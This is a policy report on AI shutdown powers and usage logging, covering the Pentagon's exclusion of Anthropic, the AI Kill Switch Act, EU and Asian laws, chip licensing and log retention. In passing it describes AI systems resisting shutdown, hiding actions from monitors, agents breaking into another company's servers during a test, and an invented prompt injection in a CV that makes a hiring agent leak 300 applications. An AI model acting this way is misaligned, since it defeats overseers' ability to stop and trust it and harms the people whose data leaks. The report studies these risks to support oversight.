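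The law firm Steptoe explains how both rulings can stand in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The appeals court accepted that the first law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but it held that the 2018 law requires no such motive, so it was enough that Claude might fail when the Pentagon needed it. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. The district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic had fixed the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the 2018 law required a bad motive too.

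ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority framed its test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If this reading survives, a developer can't reassure such a customer just by giving up the off-switch, because training a model to refuse some tasks may be reason enough to exclude the developer. All major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the reasoning could apply to Anthropic's rivals too.

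The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

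### Whether the June suspension drove buyers away

The Pentagon could find other American suppliers, but European and Asian companies that want to avoid an order from Washington need a developer in their own country or open weights. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It argues that countries now have a strong incentive to build their own advanced models or turn to less restrictive partners.

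The prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence that buyers have switched suppliers. Anthropic's total revenue grew in the following quarter, but European and Asian customers may still have spent less than they otherwise would have. Many companies would also need more than one quarter to replace a supplier.

A better test would compare foreign and American buyers before and after June. Suppose European companies reduced the share of their AI spending that went to American hosted models from 80% to 74%, while American companies reduced theirs from 85% to 83%. The extra four-point fall in Europe would be a rough estimate of the suspension's effect there. The estimate might be too low, because American customers also lost access in June and may have become more cautious. A new European model released that summer could make it too high.

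Spending figures would still leave out much of the use of open models, which people can run without paying or telling the developer. Download counts don't measure use well either, because one download can serve a company of 10,000 people, while a hobbyist may download ten models and use none. Government announcements about AI independence are also weak evidence until somebody spends the money.

The Pentagon's behaviour is stronger evidence of demand for such models, because it gave up a product it valued. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But the Pentagon has needs that few companies share, and it was objecting to restrictions on use at least as much as to the developer's ability to switch the model off. It also remained willing to buy models whose developers keep the weights secret.

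### When control drives customers to open models

A developer that insists on control may lose customers to models that nobody can control. Let h be the expected harm per task if the developer drops a control, and k the fraction of that harm the control would prevent. Suppose keeping the control drives a share x of tasks to open models, where the expected harm per task is j. Keeping it reduces total harm only if

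(1 − x)(1 − k)h + x·j < h

If the control prevents half the harm, and open models do three times as much harm per task as the developer's model would without it, keeping the control increases total harm once more than 20% of tasks move to open models. But if open models do only 80% as much harm per task as the developer's model would without the control, keeping it reduces total harm however many customers leave.

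Whether j is larger or smaller than h depends partly on how far open models trail the best hosted ones. An older model can write fraudulent emails about as well as a new one, so the lack of monitoring makes an open model more dangerous for fraud. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software takes much more ability, and an open model that trails far behind may be unable to do it. As the gap narrows, j rises for the most serious harms, and A, the extra value that keeps customers with hosted models, falls. A strict control that a developer could once keep without much risk might then drive away many customers and make their use more dangerous.

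The customers who leave may also be more likely to be planning an attack, since attackers have more reason than most to avoid monitoring. A small share of departing tasks could therefore account for a large share of the harm. But a determined attacker might use an open model regardless of the terms the developer offered honest customers, in which case dropping the control would not bring the attacker back.

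Many customers stay with hosted services because they cost less. A computer built for AI costs about the same to own whether or not it is busy. If a large service keeps its machines busy 60% of the time and a single company keeps its own busy 15% of the time, the company pays four times as much for the same amount of computing. It also has to hire people to maintain the machines. Customers who worry about losing access can keep an open model as a backup, as in the manufacturer's case. But if the developer pauses the hosted model because of a danger that the backup shares, the customer's work will continue on a model that the developer can't stop.

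A developer can also offer isolated installations to customers who would otherwise choose open weights. The developer can no longer stop the model, but it limits who has a copy and decides whether to supply the next version. This gives it some influence over customers who want to keep up with their rivals. That influence works too slowly to help in an emergency.

### What people can still control after publication

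Publishing weights ends the developer's runtime control, but a model still needs computers to run on and, if it acts as an agent, access to other people's systems. Many users of open models rent machines from a cloud provider, which can shut those machines down. But the provider may not know which model a customer is running, and confidential computing is meant to keep it from seeing. A customer who loses one provider can also take the weights to another.

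The owners of outside systems can stop an agent, whatever model it uses, by cancelling its access credentials. A bank can cancel the login an agent uses to make payments, and a company can revoke its agents' access to email. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that blocks credentials from one place. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and the software then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. But it can't stop an agent that has stolen other credentials, or prevent a model from giving someone instructions for an attack, since that requires no credentials.

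A more ambitious proposal would build the control into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". For example, an authority could issue each chip a digitally signed licence with an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and date, and stop working once the licence expired. If the authority learned of a dangerous system, it could refuse to renew the licences of the chips running it, without the owner's cooperation.

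The length of the licence would determine how quickly this worked. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, a chip would run for another 15 days on average after the authority decided not to renew its licence. One-day licences would cut this to 12 hours, but if the authority's computers failed for a day, every chip that depended on them would stop. A licence also applies to the chip, not the model, so the authority would need another way to find out which chips were running the dangerous system. Stopping those chips would also stop any harmless work running on them.

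Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but that the think tank believes they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of those chips. Chips already in use without it would keep running until they wore out or became too slow to be worth the electricity.

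Getting countries to agree may be the hardest part, because whoever issued the licences could switch off other countries' computers. A European company that ran an open model to escape an order from the US government would gain little if its chips needed a US licence. It would have good reason to buy unlicensed chips, even slower ones, unless the licences came from an authority its own government trusted.

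## Laws that require the ability to shut a model down

A shutdown mandate is a law that requires a company to keep the ability to stop its model, or that lets an authority order a shutdown. Most lawmakers who want an off-switch have proposed this simpler approach because licensing every advanced chip would take an international agreement.

Few laws require the ability to shut a model down. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law from 2020 and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly suspend a service or withdraw a licence. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the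 system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

The count means little, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws about companion chatbots, none of which requires shutting a model down. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting one that customers already use.

### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

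Perez's study of past incidents gives some idea of where a mandate would help. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as of May 2026. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand or his own judgement, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

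A system was stopped in only 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, and just 32 of those stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. In the others, a company withdrew its product (76), an agency ordered a halt (58), a court ordered one (41), or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off (34).

For each incident in which nobody stopped the system, Perez asked whether someone could have and, if not, whether they lacked the technology or the legal authority. The column for unused stops below is calculated from his other figures by subtraction.

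| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Legal authority was missing four times as often as technology, but much of the difference comes from one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-made content on platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. A developer's ability to shut down its model would do little about a fake video that is already circulating.

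For agentic systems, the missing piece was usually the technology. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that run on hosted models. The study includes only two cases of a system resisting being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

Nobody stopped 82 of the agentic incidents. Somebody apparently could have stopped 47 of them, so a duty to build a switch would not have helped in those cases. That count may be too high, because the two models initially agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez counted a stop as available when no other rule settled the question. His labels for autonomy were also among the least reliable. Even so, the figures don't support the assumption that a missing switch is the usual problem.

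### Laws in force

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to include a stop button, or something similar, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. The deployer assigns a person who may press the button, and must suspend its own use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and may allow it up to 15 working days to comply, but they can't order anyone to press the button. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

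The duty can also fall on a company that has no means of stopping the model. Under the Act, a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider. The original provider must then give the new one information and technical access, but Perez points out that the Act requires this help for checking compliance, not for emergencies.

Under a separate power, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, the largest fine would equal about 55 days of European sales, which might not be enough to enforce a long withdrawal.

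Korea's 2020 law is almost the reverse of Article 14. It lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has "good cause" not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the means of shutting down, so a company that hasn't built them might argue that it has good cause. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into emergency shutdown but doesn't require companies to be able to do it.

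Vietnam divides the responsibility more clearly. Since March 2026, developers and providers have had to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to suspend it.

None of these laws deals well with an agent that runs across several companies' systems. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model, an outside service may still carry out a payment the agent has already requested. If the deployer shuts down the agent's program, the model remains available to everyone else. No law in the survey requires the companies involved to coordinate a stop, and none fully specifies when a system may resume.

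### Export law as an emergency stop

The United States has no general law for stopping an AI system, so in June 2026 the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An executive order signed a week earlier had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government and stated that nothing in the scheme authorised compulsory licensing. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under voluntary agreements.

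Export law was poorly suited to shutting down a model because it restricts who may have access to a technology, not whether the technology runs. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using both models, including any who wanted to misuse them. Companies that now build such checks will suffer less from a similar order, but the government will no longer be able to use export law to shut their models down.

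The order also lacked the rules that a law written for this purpose might supply. According to Perez, the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. The parties worked out the conditions for restoring access as they went along.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use this power and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would not have required them to recall copies that other people controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

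The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it operates such a system, or a product that includes one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill could therefore cover a large deployer as well as the developer. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions every year.

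Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't explain how stopping output differs from shutting the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to a backup. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so these could come three months after the binding rules.

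Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It behaves in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

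The last kind has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could include a coding agent that gets around a minor restriction to finish its work. Officials might then receive so many trivial reports that they overlook a serious one.

Once the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, including a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm its compliance, which CISA then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

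Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the larger penalty may be less than the cost of obeying. In the earlier example of Anthropic's revenue, stopping a new model cost about $7 million a day, and stopping one that customers had built on cost $66 million. The penalty therefore deters least when customers depend most on the model. However, the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few large companies would openly defy a court.

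### Cases the bill might miss

In the press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the Fable 5 suspension, although it might not have applied to either.

The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI might struggle to argue that breaking into another company's servers was still part of the test. OpenAI could also argue that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. That argument is weaker if the agents also used one of OpenAI's GPT models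 that was already on sale, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

In the Fable 5 case, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, which is not one of the four kinds of incident. The Secretary could write rules requiring companies to prepare for credible risks, but could not issue an emergency order until an incident had occurred. The government might have had to rely on export law again.

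The revenue test creates another gap, because it could exempt a new, highly capable model. If regulators count each model's revenue separately, Fable 5 would have been exempt throughout 2026 because it earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could correct this by changing the definitions.

The bill also covers only developers that offer hosted access, so a developer that only publishes weights falls outside it. A developer that does both could switch off only the hosted service. The bill thus applies mainly where developers can already stop their models. However, it would also require them to be able to suspend particular users or patterns of use, which matters because a company that can only cut off everyone at once has more reason to hesitate. It would also prevent a covered company from later giving up the ability to shut its model down to please a customer.

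The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a developer that found during an emergency that its shutdown switch was broken might pay no penalty. This gives companies little reason to look for faults beforehand.

### Rival proposals in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the leading ideas but reported no consensus on what a final law would contain. Democrats will control both houses in January. *Priorities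 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their timing as uncertain under a Republican president.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,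 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

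| Law or proposal | Must companies have a switch? | Who can order a stop? | What must happen first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Authorities can order a recall, but not use of the stop button | An authority finds a risk or a breach |
| Korea's 2020 law | No, only a recommendation | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | The developer would set its own conditions | Whatever those conditions specified |
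| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has already occurred |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |

Lieu's bill lets an official act without a judge's approval, but only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's draft allows action beforehand, but only if a judge approves and the danger is much larger. Under that draft, the June order would have needed a judge's approval, and the judge might well have refused on the evidence Anthropic describes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a rule, though that doesn't make judicial approval a bad idea.

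Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says that overriding state laws contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". There is a contradiction only if the proposed law would not be a strong one.

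### Objections to kill switches

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that nobody has made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about what to shut off, because its four capabilities overlap, and about when, because its incidents range from minor disobedience to mass death. Supporters can reply that agency rules normally settle such details, but 90 days is a short time to write rules for technology that only a few companies understand.

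An attacker could also misuse a shutdown mechanism. Someone who stole the right credentials or forged an order could stop a service that millions of people rely on. Developers of hosted models already face this danger, and Lieu's bill wouldn't let officials stop a model directly, since the company would carry out each order. But every additional person who can trigger a shutdown adds some risk. Perez recommends verifying who issued a command and whether they had the authority to issue it, by means the agent can't influence.

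Securing a shutdown switch against misuse makes it slower to use. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of obtaining any given employee's credentials, and each employee is unreachable 5% of the time. If these events are independent, requiring two employees instead of one to approve a stop cuts the yearly chance that a thief can stop the model from 1% to 0.01%. It also raises the chance that the company can't stop the model immediately from 5% to almost 10%.

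Stopping a model can itself do harm, for example when a hospital loses the system it uses to sort patients by urgency. Graduated orders and a working fallback would both reduce this danger. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI. He also proposes that the law delay some irreversible actions, for instance by holding a transfer before it settles, so that stopping the model can still prevent the damage. Both proposals cost money. A hospital that adopted AI to save on staff would have to keep some of those staff, or at least their skills.

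A government could realistically abuse the power to order a shutdown. A federal court found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech in the Pentagon dispute. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows judicial review, but an order takes effect at once and has no expiry date. The Secretary has five days to answer a request for reconsideration, during which a complete stop would cost Anthropic about $915 million at its third-quarter revenue rate. Perez would require each order to state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, and to expire unless renewed.

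Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic's draft does, gives more protection but takes time. The draft's evaluators would have 72 hours just to report an imminent danger, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. Because a short stop does much less harm than a long one, a law could instead let an official order a stop of a day or two on limited evidence and require a judge to approve anything longer.

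### Whether companies would use the switch

Perez recounts a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man fell and got caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The riders would have lost nothing by pressing the button, whereas a company that stops its model may lose millions of dollars a day.

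A purely profit-seeking company counts only its own share, s, of the harm, H, that a stop would avert, so it stops the model if

p·s·H > C

where p is again the probability that the alarm is genuine and C the cost of a stop. Suppose the harm would be $10 billion, the company would bear 5% of it, and a stop costs $20 million. The company should stop at a probability above 4%. If society's only cost were the same $20 million, society would want it to stop at 0.2%.

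Requiring a switch changes this calculation only a little. Without a switch, the company might have to spend another $30 million on emergency engineering and repairs, and would wait to shut the model down until the probability reached 10%. The requirement lowers that threshold to 4%, which is an improvement but still twenty times too high.

A mandate might also raise s, the company's share of the harm. People harmed by a model could more easily persuade a court that the company was to blame if it had a working switch and evidence of danger but kept the model running. If this doubled the company's share to 10%, it would shut the model down at 2%. But the reporting rule in Lieu's bill could weaken this effect. The 15 days begin when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that would rather not report one has a reason not to investigate closely.

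Some supporters expect the mandate to increase the use of AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicts that developers with reliable shutdown will release products sooner and enter "higher-stakes markets". If he is right, the added revenue could cover the cost of complying. Wider use would also make the switch more important, because a failure could do more harm, and more expensive to use, because a shutdown would disrupt more customers.

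An emergency order overcomes the company's reluctance, but officials must first learn of the danger. OpenAI didn't connect the Hugging Face breach to its own agents until after an alert on 19 July, so if the bill had applied, the company could have waited until early August to report it. By then it would have been too late for officials to stop the breach, though they could still have investigated it.

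The provision most likely to change a company's behaviour covers moving customers to a backup system or an earlier model, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider it. A working fallback lowers C, so a company needs less evidence before it stops a model. If the rules required a fallback and regular rehearsals, every covered company would have to pay for them, and none would lose business to a covered rival that hadn't. Developers below the revenue threshold, and those that only publish weights, would still have the advantage of not paying.

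## Laws that require usage logs

An official who orders a shutdown, or decides when a model may restart, has to know what the model did. Few laws impose a logging duty, which is a duty to record how an AI system is used and keep the records for a set time. The laws that do impose one let companies decide much of what the records contain.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose an agent has emailed confidential files to a stranger. Each part of its log would answer a different question.

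| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model to test, and which other customers are running it |
| Instructions, including retrieved memory and any outside text the agent read | Whether somebody asked for the action, or a false memory or hidden instruction caused it |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did outside the conversation, and what people need to undo |
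| Approvals, refusals and the decisions of automated checks | Whether a person or a check let the action through |
| Times | The order of events, and how long people took to react |
| Account and credentials | Who started the run, and which logins to cancel |

The log also needs the model's actual replies, because running the same requests again would probably produce different ones.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs aren't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. These logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. Many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what, or from overseers who didn't use their powers. An entry that reads "approved, 14:02" doesn't show whether the reviewer had authority over the files or had opened the request. Recording what was on the reviewer's screen,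 and for how long, would help show whether the reviewer considered the request before approving it.

Investigators often have to combine logs from several companies. If an agent makes a tool call every three seconds and two companies' clocks differ by ten seconds, they can't tell from the timestamps alone which of three or four calls caused an event. Companies can avoid this by attaching the same identifier to a request wherever it goes.

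Storage is not a serious obstacle. An agent that takes 200 actions a day and produces 1,000 tokens per action generates about 150 megabytes of new text in six months. Logging every request in full, including the history that the software resends each time, would take about 15 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these records: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation in use. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a log of each request to the model can serve all three, while records of training runs and data versions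 help engineers trace a fault back to the training data.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention instructions, tool calls or approvals, so a provider might record little more than errors and times and argue that it had complied.

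Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company counts as a provider even if the underlying model is someone else's. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, but other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

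Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which some developers store text. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents in July 2026. Text stored for 30 days would have gone back only to June, missing the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. Six months of stored text would have included that activity, since it would have gone back to January.

The phrase "under their control" weakens both duties. If a developer runs an agent on its own servers and deletes the records, a deployer that never received them has nothing to keep. The system must still be able to record logs, but that doesn't guarantee anyone has a complete copy.

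These duties apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks university applicants would probably need a log, but a coding agent that could delete a company's customer database might not.

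The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in setting technical standards and establishing the national bodies that would assess compliance. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed areas. The law didn't change the wording of the three logging articles.

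Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore avoid the logging duty by launching an agent in November 2027 and making no significant changes to its design. Few companies leave an agent unchanged for long, so how many agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

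The amending law also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess its compliance. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It could cover an agent built by the model's developer, but usually not one that another company built on the same model.

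### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 and calls it an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies following the Code's safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release and to tracking and reporting incidents.

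Much of this tracking relies on information from outside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that developers must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. The Code lists privacy-preserving logging only as one example of how a developer might monitor use.

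The developer has between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, which must be reported within 2 days. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The report must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. A developer would need good records to answer all this, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it only has to answer to the best of its knowledge and can approximate unclear dates. A developer that stored nothing can therefore submit a report with little detail without breaking the Code, so the reporting requirement gives it little reason to refuse a customer who wants zero data retention.

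### American and Chinese rules

American state laws mostly require companies to keep or publish documents about a model, not records of its use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed also required developers to keep test results detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but such results don't cover what a customer's agent did in actual use.

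Perez says state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose. None of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies what companies must preserve when someone stops a system. But his survey was about powers to stop AI, not logging, so it doesn't show whether a newer measure such as Illinois's SB 315 requires usage records.

China's broader duty comes from general internet law. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, a service that gives a user AI-made content without a visible label must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Neither rule specifies the records that matter most for an agent, such as tool calls and approvals. A network log may show only that an account connected at a certain time, so investigators could rely on finding those records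 only if agent-specific rules required them.

### Preserving evidence after an order

The AI Kill Switch Act is the federal bill on shutdowns. Under the text before the US House of Representatives, a company that receives an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and "telemetry" as soon as practicable. The bill doesn't define telemetry, which usually means measurements that software collects automatically, such as error rates and numbers of requests. It's unclear whether the term includes what users and the model wrote. The bill also doesn't say how long the company must preserve the material.

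Investigators need both a model's weights and its usage records to repeat a faulty run. They can use the weights to test whether the model tends to behave dangerously, but not to recover past conversations. The records show what happened, though investigators may be unable to tell from them how often it would happen again.

The bill doesn't require companies to record anything beforehand, and they must preserve existing records only once the government orders it. Suppose a developer deletes text after 30 days, notices an incident a week after it happens, and takes the full 15 days to report it. The government then has eight days to issue an order before the first relevant records are deleted. Requiring companies to stop deleting as soon as they learn of an incident would close this gap and affect only the few customers involved.

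### Rebuilding one incident

In an invented case, a recruitment agency in Europe builds an agent and launches it in January 2028. The agent reads job applications, ranks them and emails the applicants. It uses another company's model, and both the agent and the model run in a third company's cloud under zero data retention. One applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent emails 300 other people's applications to an outside address.

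Hiring is one of the Act's listed areas, so the agent is high-risk. The agency is both its provider and its deployer, so it has both logging duties.

| Record | Who is likely to have it | Must they keep it under the AI Act's logging articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, including the text of the CV | The agency | Not clearly, because Article 12 doesn't specify this content |
| Emails and other tool calls | The agency | Probably, as events relevant to risk |
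| Approvals | The agency | Probably, if they are relevant to monitoring |
| Exact version of the model | The developer, and the agency if the developer supplies it | The agency probably, the developer no |
| The model's full reasoning | Often nobody after the reply | No |
| Logins and use of computing power | The cloud company | No |

An investigator could reconstruct most of what happened if the agency had logged its requests and replies in full. The agency's software assembled every request and carried out every action, so the agency could have recorded most of what the developer doesn't keep under zero retention. The main exception is the model's full reasoning, because developers often give customers only a summary. If the agency had logged only tool calls and times, the investigator would see that 300 applications went out but might never find the instruction that caused it.

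The agency could demand some of the missing records in its contract. Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine. The agreement could require the developer to include with each reply the exact model version and any warnings from its checks.

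The agency must also be able to find its own records. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

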